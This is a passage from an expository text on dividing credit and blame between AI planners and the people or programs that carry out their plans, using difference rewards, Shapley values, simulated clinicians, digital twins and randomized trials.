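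Individual credit can be worth using despite such errors. On 15 of 16 tasks, Bui and colleagues' method had the highest average score of the methods they compared, and difference rewards produced the best firefighters in Moghaddasi's simulator. But when an agent clears a strip, difference rewards leave out the burning that the strip prevents in later steps. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps to include it. Replaying to the end of the fire would include every later effect, but each replay could then take up to 100 steps instead of one.

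### A planner and its workers

A team of language-model agents divides labour more like the shop does. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training both a planner, which breaks a question into subtasks, and workers, which carry them out by searching the web or running code. The same language model plays every role, with different instructions for each.

SHARP measures a worker's contribution by blanking out the worker's report, keeping the rest of the record and having the planner answer again. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the worker's credit is the original score minus the new one. This is a difference reward, because it removes only one worker at a time from the full team, although the paper describes it as an approximation of the Shapley value.

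In one example, the planner had to find what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. It gave the right answer, 92 percent, with a worker's report and guessed 85 percent without it, so the worker's credit was 1. Another question asked which party the governor of Virginia belonged to in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the planner's answer reflected this. With the report blanked out, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the scoring counted as right. This scoring mistake gave the worker a credit of −1 for an accurate report.

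The planner's credit comes from the workers' credits:

planner's credit = λ × average over the workers of max(worker's credit, 0)

The constant λ sets how much this credit counts. A worker can have positive credit only if the team's answer was right, so the planner gets nothing from this formula after a wrong answer. After a right answer, it gets λ times the proportion of workers whose reports were essential to that answer. If two workers find the same fact, blanking out either report alone changes nothing, so the planner gets no credit for sensibly arranging a backup. It still receives a separate reward that goes to every agent when the answer is right.

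This formula never compares the plan with another plan. In the four-cell table, it would base the planner's credit on the 0.50 that the owner adds over an average shopkeeper, not on the 0.40 that the AI plan adds over the holiday discount. The formula may help train a planner to assign useful subtasks, but it does not measure what the planner contributed.

SHARP's average score over four sets of questions was 32.6 percent, against 30.8 percent for the best competing method, which gave the planner and workers a shared reward. On MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts, the results were:

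| Credit used in training | Right answers on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| Shared reward only | 47.0% |
| Shared reward and planner's credit | 47.6% |
| Shared reward and workers' credit | 48.0% |
| Shared reward and both kinds of credit | 50.8% |

The test had only 200 questions, so the full method's lead is seven or eight questions, and the planner's credit alone adds about one. Training took almost twice as long because SHARP makes eight attempts at every question and needs an extra run for each worker in each attempt. After training, 13 percent of the workers' reports turned a wrong answer into a right one, 4 percent did the opposite, and the rest made no difference to the score.

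Masking a human worker means different things for different jobs. Suppose an AI agent hires someone to check whether a storefront is open, then uses the report to answer a question. The agent can answer again with the report blanked out, and the comparison is as good as for a software worker because only software acts after the report arrives. But the shop's owner does more than send a report. Blanking out her messages would leave the bundles assembled and the texts sent. Masking her work would require running the same month with nobody doing it, or with an average shopkeeper in her place.

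Even in software, removing the executor can be impossible. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of language models in which a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. To test the Thinker's contribution, they removed it and had the Solver answer from the question alone. They did not define an equivalent test for the Solver, because without the Solver there would be no answer to score. Instead, the Solver's reward combines the pair's result with the Solver's result when working alone.

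Compared with a shared reward, this credit raised scores on the main mathematics test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models trained with one algorithm. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model's score fell from 57.5 to 45 percent. With a second training algorithm, another model's score on the main test fell from 87 to 84.4 percent.

The Thinker's credit is valid only if the Solver's solo attempt does not depend on what the Thinker has just written. Software can meet this condition by starting a fresh copy of the Solver, but an owner who has read the AI plan cannot then work as if they had not read it.

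### Difference rewards against Shapley values

In the StarCraft battles, Shapley values did best where coordination mattered most. A comparison on medical diagnosis had the opposite result. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), teams of three GPT-5 agents acted as specialists and discussed patients with rare diseases for up to three rounds. Each team produced a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses.

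Hu and colleagues used credit to pick out the most valuable remarks from discussions of 30 cases. They had a language model turn these remarks into written advice, which they gave to teams in later discussions. They did not retrain the model. The simplest way of assigning credit was to divide the team's score according to a language model's ratings of each remark. They also tried difference rewards, with silence as the default action, and Shapley values estimated from a sample of the possible orders. Both of these methods measured the team's progress within a round. The table gives the share of cases in which the right disease appeared at or near the top of the list.

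| Credit used to choose the advice | First | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of each remark | 39% | 51% | 61% | 75% |
| Difference rewards | 40% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
| Shapley approximation | 35% | 49% | 59% | 75% |

Difference rewards did best on the strictest measures, while all three methods did about equally well on the top ten. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of remark each method favoured. A remark that settles the diagnosis makes a large difference to the full team, so it ranks highly under difference rewards. Shapley values also average in its effect on smaller groups, which dilutes the credit. Remarks that help the team to agree, such as advice to integrate colleagues' comments, earn a little credit in many groups, so they rise in the ranking even though they rarely identify the disease.

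They also blame random error from sampling too few orders. But with three agents, calculating Shapley values exactly requires results for only eight groups, including the full team and the empty one, and difference rewards already use four of them. The exact values would have shown whether the averaging or the sampling was at fault.

The paper gives no margins of error, and all the advice came from 30 cases, so the one-point lead of difference rewards over simple ratings could easily be chance. The five-point lead over Shapley values is more substantial. It makes sense for this task, since choosing remarks requires ranking them but not dividing a fixed sum. Hu and colleagues still recommend Shapley values where fairness matters most and the budget allows.

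### What a human executor takes away

The methods in these studies rely on four conditions, though not every method needs all of them.

| Condition | How software meets it | With a human executor |
|---|---|---|
| A state that someone can reset | The researcher restores the fire or the text so far | **Lost.** Nobody can return the person or the shop to the first of the month |
| A default action | The agent does nothing, or its report is blank | **Kept**, but someone has to choose a realistic substitute, such as the owner's own discount |
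| Teammates with fixed policies | The researcher freezes the programs during a replay | **Lost.** The person learns, gets tired and may react to being scored |
| Many repetitions | The computer runs thousands or millions of them | **Lost for one person.** A trial can use many people, but it measures average credit |

A learned critic does not have to meet the first condition, but it still needs many repetitions. In the wildfire simulator, it assigned credit incorrectly even with millions of recorded actions to learn from.

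## Simulations that put a model in the person's place

Researchers can replace the person with a stand-in model, a program that simulates the person's behaviour. The whole team is then software, so researchers can reset it, hold its behaviour fixed and run it thousands of times, conditions that are lost when a real person takes part. The resulting credit is correct for the stand-in, but whether it is also correct for the person depends on how closely the stand-in behaves like them.

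### A programmed clinician

The most detailed example is a simulated hospital for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Triantafyllou and colleagues, in their work on agent-specific effects, adapted a simulator from Oberst and Sontag so that an AI system and a programmed clinician treat each patient together. The patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and a one-in-five chance of diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, which are the possible combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinician accepts the recommendation or overrides it with another treatment. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

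The researchers used the same algorithm to produce treatment policies for the clinician and the AI system. The clinician's policy was based on the simulator's true probabilities, while the AI system's was based on slightly wrong ones that exaggerated the benefits of antibiotics and understated those of vasopressors. This gave the clinician a reason to override the AI system. When the researchers tested each policy on 1,000 simulated patients, the numbers of bad outcomes were similar, but the clinician's patients tended to go home sooner.

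A trust parameter sets how often the simulated clinician overrides recommendations, and higher trust means fewer overrides. The rate is the same whatever the patient's condition, so the simulated clinician is no more likely to override a harmful recommendation than a good one. Suppose four of ten recommendations are harmful and two clinicians each override four. The one who chooses at random will catch 1.6 of the harmful ones on average, while the one who overrides whenever she notices a problem might catch all four and deserve much more credit.

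The programmed clinician's behaviour is therefore assumed, not derived from observing a doctor, and the shares of credit and blame in these simulations describe the program.

### One patient's treatment

In a follow-up, Triantafyllou and colleagues examine the case of a simulated patient whose treatment failed. In round 10, the AI system recommended antibiotics and ventilation, and the clinician accepted the recommendation. Using the noise assumptions described earlier, the researchers inferred the random factors behind the recorded events, then reran the case, changing only the clinician's decision. If the clinician had overridden the recommendation and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82 percent chance of success.

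The change would have altered the patient's condition and led the AI system and the clinician to decide differently in later rounds, and either effect could have helped. To separate these effects, the researchers imagine a patient who gets the original treatment in round 10, followed by the decisions that would have come after the changed treatment.

| Treatment in round 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
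|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0% |
| Original | Those that would have followed the change | 37.4% |
| Changed | Those that would have followed the change | 82% |

The different decisions account for 37.4 of the 82 percentage points, or 45.6 percent of the effect. The patient's altered condition accounts for the other 44.6 points, or 54.4 percent.

This split depends on the order of the comparisons, just as the planner's and owner's shares depended on which came first. Any interaction between the new treatment and the later decisions is attributed to the patient's condition in the published order, but would be attributed to the decisions if the order were reversed.

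The researchers then use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6 percent between the two parties. The AI system's later recommendations account for 26.5 percent, which leaves 19.1 percent for the clinician's own later decisions. The researchers suggest how an investigator might use this result to assign blame for the decision in round 10. Suppose the clinician should have known how the treatment would affect the patient, but could not have predicted how the AI system would respond, perhaps because this version of it was new. The clinician then gets 73.5 percent of the blame, which is the 54.4 percent that ran through the patient's condition plus the 19.1 percent that ran through the clinician's later decisions.

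The 73.5 percent is a share of the effect of one decision, the clinician's acceptance of the recommendation, and not the clinician's share of the blame for the failed treatment. The calculation does not examine the AI system's decision to recommend ventilation. To judge that decision, an investigator would have to start again with a different recommendation in round 10 and work out whether the clinician would have accepted it.

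### How the shares change with trust

Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 600 failed treatments and varied the clinician's trust in the AI system. They found 8,728 ways that changing one decision by either party would have raised the chance of success to at least 80 percent. As trust rose, the share of the effect that came through the clinician's later decisions fell, reaching zero at complete trust, while the AI system's share rose.

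This trend follows from how the simulation works. A program that never overrides does not change later treatments, so no effect can pass through it. The trend is a useful check that the method behaves sensibly, but it is not a finding about doctors.

At intermediate levels of trust, the clinician's responses matter a great deal. The earlier paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues examined changes to the AI system's recommendations that would very probably have saved the patient. Even with the trust parameter at 0.6, which they consider high, nearly 40 percent of these changes had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician's behaviour alone. The mistake described earlier, crediting the AI system for the clinician's reaction, would therefore be common. The proportion may be different in ordinary cases, where changing one decision is less likely to reverse the outcome.

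The researchers also suggest using the shares to infer how far a clinician trusts an AI system. In a real hospital, counting how often the clinician overrides the system would be simpler.

### Why a planner can get zero credit

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested their method on a team that closely resembles a planner and its executors. The planner is a language model that cannot move anything itself. It instructs two software actors, which fetch coloured objects and deliver them across a grid where some squares carry penalties. Another program sends the planner updates on what the actors have found and picked up.

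In the recorded run, the planner told both actors to pick up pink objects, the most valuable kind. The researchers then forced the second actor to disobey and take a green one. The planner responded sensibly by sending that actor to the green delivery point. In the published rerun, the green object earned 30 points less than the pink one, but the new route incurred 45 fewer penalty points and took two fewer steps. The team's total rose from 183.2 to 199.

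When the researchers divided up the effect that ran through later decisions, they attributed all of it to the second actor and none to the planner or the first actor. The first actor got no share because it behaved exactly as before. The planner changed its instructions, so its zero share needs a different explanation.

The cause is the same as when an analyst swaps the owner's plan but keeps her recorded actions, which gives every plan a score of zero. To measure the effect that passes through a group of agents, the analyst gives its members the later actions they would have taken after the change, while everyone outside the group repeats the recorded actions. An agent's Shapley value depends on what it adds by joining each group. When the planner joins, its new instructions replace the recorded ones, but the analyst has already fixed every actor's later actions, so no actor can respond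 and the planner adds nothing to any group. The same is true of any agent that affects the world only through others' actions, however good its plans are.

A second experiment shows that this zero would be a misleading measure of a plan's value. The researchers kept the actors the same but changed the planner's instruction to tell the second actor to pick up the green object. The total effect on the team's reward was the same as when they had forced the actor to disobey. The method still assigned the whole effect to the second actor, because the new instruction affected the reward through that actor's response.

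The score therefore identifies whose later actions carried an effect, which can help an investigator find out whether a recommendation worked through a person's reaction. It should not determine what a planner earns. To value a plan, an analyst has to change it and let the person respond, as in the four-cell table.

The AI system in the simulated hospital avoids zero credit only because of how the simulator records an accepted recommendation. When the clinician does not override, the simulator records no treatment decision by the clinician and applies the AI system's treatment directly to the patient. If it instead recorded the clinician as giving the recommended treatment, the AI system would act only through the clinician, and its later recommendations would get no credit at any level of trust. A clinician who accepted everything would then get all the credit for later decisions instead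 of none, although the events at the bedside would be the same. The shop matches this alternative, because nothing in a plan happens until the owner does it.

### Blame based on estimated behaviour

The researchers knew exactly how their clinician would behave because they had programmed it, but someone investigating a real team has to estimate people's behaviour from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues also examined what happens when these estimates are wrong, in the 2021 paper where they proved their impossibility result for blame.

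They propose a standard called Blackstone consistency. A rule that works from estimated behaviour meets it if it never gives any agent more blame than the original rule would with full knowledge of how everyone behaves. The standard is named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

The simplest way to apply the Shapley value under uncertainty is to use a point estimate, the single best estimate of everyone's behaviour. A more cautious investigator can consider every plausible pattern of behaviour and use the one that gives the team its best result, so that the total blame never exceeds the real shortfall. The most cautious approach, and the only one of the three that is Blackstone-consistent, is to calculate each agent's blame under every plausible pattern and assign that agent the lowest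 figure.

The earlier example of the two sales shows the difference. The planner proposed nothing. Someone has to assign blame before the month's accounts are ready, and nobody knows whether the owner proposed nothing or a small sale.

| What the owner really did | Blame with full knowledge | Using the team's best case | Using each party's lowest blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed nothing | Planner $1,000, owner $1,000 | Planner $0, owner $1,100 | Planner $0, owner $1,000 |
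| Proposed a small sale | Planner $0, owner $1,100 | Planner $0, owner $1,100 | Planner $0, owner $1,000 |

The team's best case is the small sale, which earns $900. If the owner really proposed nothing, assuming the best about her raises her blame by $100, because the Shapley value can assign more blame for a better result. Using each party's lowest blame avoids this but leaves $1,000 of the $2,000 shortfall unassigned if she proposed nothing, and $100 of the $1,100 shortfall if she proposed a small sale.

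Triantafyllou and colleagues tested these approaches on two simulated teams, one with an agent that could override another's moves and one with four agents moving through a network. They added errors of increasing size to the estimates of how the agents behaved. Point estimates usually assigned too much blame, and the excess grew with the error. The Blackstone-consistent version of the Shapley value never assigned too much blame to anyone, but it assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew.

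They also compared Blackstone-consistent versions of other rules. Average participation, their compromise between efficiency and good incentives, stayed closest to the result it would give with full knowledge, although the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. A rule that blames each agent for what it could have fixed alone assigned no blame, even when the errors were fairly small. A human executor's behaviour is hard to estimate, so a rule that protects everyone from unfair blame may leave most of a loss unassigned.

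### Whether a human alone would have failed

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use a simpler comparison. They measure the blame for introducing an AI system by how much it raises the chance of failure compared with a human working alone, and they allow a discount if the system saves time or money. They call a single failure "avoidable" if a human alone would have avoided it, and "inevitable" otherwise. They then check whether the AI system passed the case to a human.

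In their first case study, Qi and colleagues used letters in which eighth graders argued that computers are good or bad for society. Two people had graded each letter from 1 to 6, and the final score was normally the sum of the two grades. The researchers replaced one grader with GPT-4 and compared the new totals with the original scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the agreement was 0.478. They subtracted this from 1 to get a degree of blameworthiness of 0.522.

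This calculation doesn't follow their own definition, because it compares the mixed team with perfect agreement instead of with a human-only team. Two new human graders would probably also have disagreed with some of the original scores, and the 0.522 isn't adjusted for that. The study also doesn't separate avoidable grading errors from unavoidable ones.

The second case study uses 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which show pneumonia. A simple neural network represents the AI system and passes uncertain cases to a stronger network, which represents the doctor. Together, the two networks scored 0.831 on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, compared with 0.896 for the stronger network alone.

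| Would the "doctor" alone have made the error? | Did the AI system pass the case on? | Errors | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 73 | The AI system and the designer of the rule for passing cases on |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI system and the designer of the rule for passing cases on |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The human who decided |

The AI system and the designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although the "doctor" would have avoided only 73. The difference comes from the judgment, described earlier, that an AI system should always allow for the chance that a human could help.

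Sorting the errors was easy because the stronger network could read every image, including those the AI system had kept. A hospital could do much the same by having a real doctor read those images without seeing the AI system's answers, but the owner can't check a failed month this way.

### Models learned from recorded play

A stand-in can also learn from recordings of people. Much of this work uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must make and deliver soups quickly. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained some agents by having them play with copies of themselves or with similar agents. These agents did very well with one another, but when paired with a model that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The researchers also tried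 a planning algorithm that took the partner's behaviour into account, but it gained an advantage only when it had the exact human model it was playing with.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes how to build such a model by behaviour cloning. Given recorded situations from the game and the move a person made in each, a program learns to predict the probability of every possible move. The researchers had only 28 to 31 usable recordings of two people playing together for each of four new kitchens.

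*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by these learned models with games played by people in three kitchens, and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play. According to the paper, tests with the models therefore cannot fully compare different methods. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) returned to human partners and had 40 people each play six rounds with different AI agents in two difficult kitchens.

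Researchers still use simulated stand-ins for people because they are convenient. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports how well its agents score with "human proxies". It also measures how accurately an agent predicts its partner's next move. The researchers infer the predicted move from the agent's prediction of the kitchen's next state.

Dividing credit requires a harder kind of prediction, because valuing the AI plan means estimating what the owner would have done over a whole month with a different plan. Recordings of her work with the AI plan contain few of the situations that the other plan would have led to, so a model trained to imitate her has little data on how she would act in them.

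### Digital twins

Another kind of stand-in is a digital twin, a language model that receives detailed information about one person and then answers new questions as that person would. For example, a company could give a model the owner's past messages and have it predict what she would have done with her holiday discount.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a widely used dataset of 2,058 Americans, whose digital twins matched their answers with an accuracy of about 0.72. People don't always give the same answers when asked again later, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own accuracy in repeating their answers. This raises the figure to about 0.88.

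Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins from this dataset a harder test. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Each twin answered the same questions, using its person's answers to more than 500 earlier ones. On a seven-point scale, an answer one point away from the person's received an accuracy score of 0.83. The table shows how well the twins predicted individuals.

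| Information given to the language model | Accuracy for individuals | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The detailed information improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given nothing about the person, and did not improve it significantly over a model given 14 demographic facts. It was more useful for predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Results were similar with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

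The twins' group averages differed from the human ones by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error to expect from asking only eight randomly chosen people. The difference was significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes.

The twins could match group averages without predicting individuals' answers. Shuffling their answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged but remove any information about particular people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) therefore tested group and individual predictions separately in 12 classic experiments. They measured how much the experimental treatment changed the average answer, in standard deviations, and whether the twins could predict which participants would be above or below their experimental group's average.

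| Experiment | Effect on people's average | Effect on twins' average | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same choice in different words) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring (an irrelevant number shown first) | 0.925 | 0.119 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost (money already spent) | −0.620 | 0.908 | 0.000 |
| Proportion dominance (a larger share against a larger number) | 0.224 | −0.040 | 0.260 |

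In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well but gave almost no information about individuals. In the proportion experiment, their correlation with individuals was the highest of any experiment, but they got the direction of the average effect wrong. The median correlation was 0.028. Wang and colleagues also considered a study that had recruited only 90 percent of its planned participants. In 500 trials for each experiment, the twins never made up for the missing 10 percent.

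Newer models improved more at predicting group averages than at predicting individuals. In another test, about how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, the error in group results fell from 44.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini to 23.3 with GPT-5.4, but the average correlation with individuals rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar weakness in predicting personality. Many of the models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of people in general, which can produce a low average error without describing any individual accurately. GPT-4 was a partial exception.

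Some of the errors Peng and colleagues found would matter for credit. Their twins varied less than people did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also tended to have perfect factual knowledge, reason better than people, and be more accepting of technology such as hiring algorithms. A twin of the owner might therefore follow an AI plan more willingly and competently than she would. These tests compared answers to questions, and predicting a month of someone's work is probably harder.

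### How a wrong prediction changes credit

The four-cell table makes it possible to calculate how much such errors would matter. Suppose the owner makes up the bundles in 80 percent of the months when she has the AI plan. She succeeds 90 percent of the time when she makes them and 40 percent of the time when she doesn't. Her success rate is then 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80, as in the table. A stand-in that always makes up the bundles would succeed 90 percent of the time. In general:

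error in success rate = error in predicted behaviour × difference that the behaviour makes

Here the error is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. A mistake about an unimportant detail, such as the colour of the price tags, would not change the success rate or the credit.

The effect on credit depends on the formula. A difference reward that uses the mistaken rate changes by the full 0.10. A Shapley value changes by 0.05, because it averages two comparisons and each rate appears in only one of them. The table shows the Shapley values for this stand-in and for two others that behave like the average shopkeeper.

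| Source of the owner's success rates | Rate with the discount | Rate with the AI plan | Planner's credit | Owner's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner herself | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Stand-in that always makes up the bundles | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average-like stand-in for the discount only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average-like stand-in for both plans | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

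The third row is the most realistic. A software company would have records of the owner's results with the AI plan and would need a stand-in only to predict how she would have done with her own discount. If the stand-in behaves like an average shopkeeper, it underestimates how well she would have done, so the planner's and the owner's credit are swapped and the planner gets credit for skill she had before she subscribed.

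In the last row, the owner gets no credit because her contribution is the difference between her and an average shopkeeper, and the stand-in lacks that difference. This is a serious problem for digital twins, because they are worst at predicting differences between individuals. Averaging over thousands of owners would not help if every stand-in erred towards the average in the same way.

Errors can also accumulate over a series of decisions. A stand-in that predicts each decision correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 36 percent chance of getting all 20 decisions in a long sepsis case right. Not every wrong prediction changes the outcome, so estimates of credit can still be accurate despite some errors. In a simulated network with six agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues still got reasonably good estimates of agent-specific effects when their figures for how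 often each agent moved at random were off by up to five percentage points. No comparable test exists for a stand-in for a real person, because nobody knows the true credit.

Researchers can correct the average error of a model standing in for people by measuring some real people. In the test on political attitudes, Wang and colleagues used 500 people's answers to correct GPT-5.4's predictions for a different sample. The gap between the model's group results and the original human results fell from 26.5 points to 3.7. They applied the same correction to everyone in a group, so it could not show which individuals the model had misjudged. This kind of correction could improve an estimate of average credit, but it would not show what this owner would have done with her discount.

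## Randomized experiments with human executors

Randomly assigning plans to real people fills one column of the four-cell table without stand-ins. A researcher must also vary the executor to fill both columns.

### A trial that fills all four cells

Suppose a researcher recruits 400 similar shops and runs each for one month. The researcher randomly assigns each shop either the AI plan or the holiday discount, and either an average shopkeeper or an owner like the one in the example, with 100 shops in each cell of the table. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design and usually summarize the results with main effects. A main effect is the difference one factor makes, averaged over the settings of the other.

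For the plan, the main effect is the average of the two success rates with the AI plan minus the average of the two rates with the discount. This is the planner's Shapley value with its terms in a different order:

(0.30 + 0.80) / 2 − (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = [(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.40)] / 2 = 0.25

The same calculation for the executor gives 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, which is the owner's Shapley value. The ordinary main effects in such an experiment equal the Shapley values for any four rates, as long as the researcher gives every cell equal weight.

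The design also shows how precisely a trial can measure each kind of credit. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A single month's result counts as 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and an average over 100 shops has a standard error of at most 0.5 / √100 = 0.05. When a researcher adds or subtracts independent averages, the squares of their standard errors add up. A difference reward compares two cells, so its standard error is at most √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. The interaction combines all four cells, so its standard error is at most √4 × 0.05 = 0.10. The Shapley value combines all four cells and then halves the result, so its standard error is at most 0.05.

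| Quantity | Value in the example | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Owner's Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Planner's difference reward | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| Owner's difference reward | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Interaction | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 |

Measuring the interaction as precisely as the Shapley values would take 1,600 shops, four times as many. The Shapley values are also imprecise. In the example, the planner's share of the gain is 42 percent, but a trial with 400 shops could only place it between about 30 and 54 percent. Nor could the trial show whether the planner or the owner contributed more. The owner's Shapley value exceeds the planner's by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.07, so the true gap could be zero.

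These figures assume 400 separate shops. Ten months from each of 40 shops would also make 400 cases, but months in the same shop tend to resemble each other, so they would contain less information.

A researcher can measure the shopkeeper's share fairly only by randomly assigning shopkeepers to shops. If shopkeepers stay in their own shops and only the plans are assigned at random, the planner's figures are still valid because they compare plans among shopkeepers of the same kind. The researcher can also measure the interaction between plan and shopkeeper, but it then reflects the shopkeepers' locations as well as their skill.

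A researcher who wants only the planner's difference reward has no reason to include average shopkeepers. Giving each plan to 200 owners like her reduces the standard error from 0.07 to 0.05, but the experiment then provides estimates for only one column of the table.

### One kind of executor

The most direct test of AI plans executed by people is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), in which 43 researchers carried out ideas for studies of language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Participants named the topics they were willing to work on and were randomly assigned an idea. They spent an average of about 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and the code.

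Neither the participants nor the reviewers knew where an idea came from. This avoids a problem with any trial in the shop, where an owner may work harder on her own discount or on a plan she paid for.

Other experts had already scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out, so the researchers could compare the two sets of scores.

| Score from 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
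|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas, a difference of 1.35. That difference is the sum of the AI ideas' 0.79-point lead before execution and their 0.56-point deficit afterward. More than half of it therefore comes from how highly reviewers rated the AI ideas on paper, and it would have been large even if both kinds of idea had scored the same after execution.

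Only the final gap between AI and human ideas matters for credit. With a human idea as the reference plan, the AI planner's difference reward is −0.56 points. Human ideas scored significantly higher overall if each of the 181 reviews is treated as a separate observation, but the gap is not significant if each idea is one observation. Counting by idea is better because reviews of the same project are not independent, since several reviewers may notice the same flaw. The trial therefore shows that AI ideas looked better than they turned out to be, but leaves open whether they were worse than human ideas.

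The scores before execution resemble a critic's predictions in reinforcement learning, and they were about as unreliable as a guide to credit. When judging an unexecuted idea, reviewers often assumed that its method would work. After execution, they considered the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. On most measures, an idea's first score was only weakly related to its final one. AI ideas that scored higher on excitement before execution tended to score lower on it afterward.

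A fair comparison also requires people to carry out the plans they receive. Si and colleagues allowed changes to the details of an experiment but not to the method, and checked every change. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups. Reviewers rated how faithfully each project followed its idea, averaging 6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones.

To save time and money, the executors replaced human judges with automatic scoring in six projects, all based on AI ideas. One of these ideas had impressed its first reviewers partly because native speakers of several languages would rate the output. The executor had a language model do the rating instead, and a later reviewer criticized the project for it. The executor made this change, but the planner had proposed something too expensive for a three-month project. The trial counts the loss against the plan, which is reasonable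 if most researchers would have made the same change. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the main result.

Dropout can bias a comparison even when participants are randomly assigned. Of the 66 participants who started, 23 did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest gave personal reasons. If some of them had really lost faith in a poor idea, the results from finished projects would be too favourable to whichever group had more such ideas. The groups also differed somewhat by chance. Participants with AI ideas knew their topics slightly better but spent an average of 94 hours on the work, compared with 113 for those with human ideas.

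The trial compared AI and human ideas using only one kind of executor, qualified researchers. Without results from another kind, such as beginners, it cannot show how much the researchers contributed or whether the difference between AI and human ideas depends on who carries them out. It also covered only ideas about how to prompt language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model that much stronger ones have since replaced. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that AI-generated papers fell short of human ones by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution quality. These gaps do not show how much a better idea would have improved the finished paper. Measuring that would require the same kind of executor to work on both a better and a worse idea.

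Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a larger trial at the other end of the skill range. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on a demanding sequence of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

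With so few successes, this result is compatible with the models having cut the chance of completion to a quarter of what it was without them, or having multiplied it by more than two and a half. The difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points. A trial of this size would detect a doubling of the completion rate less than half the time.

The language models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. The group with the models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant, and its members tended to get further through the intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished,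 so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. A planner's credit can therefore depend on which outcome is counted, since these models had no detectable effect on complete success but get some credit when progress is measured.

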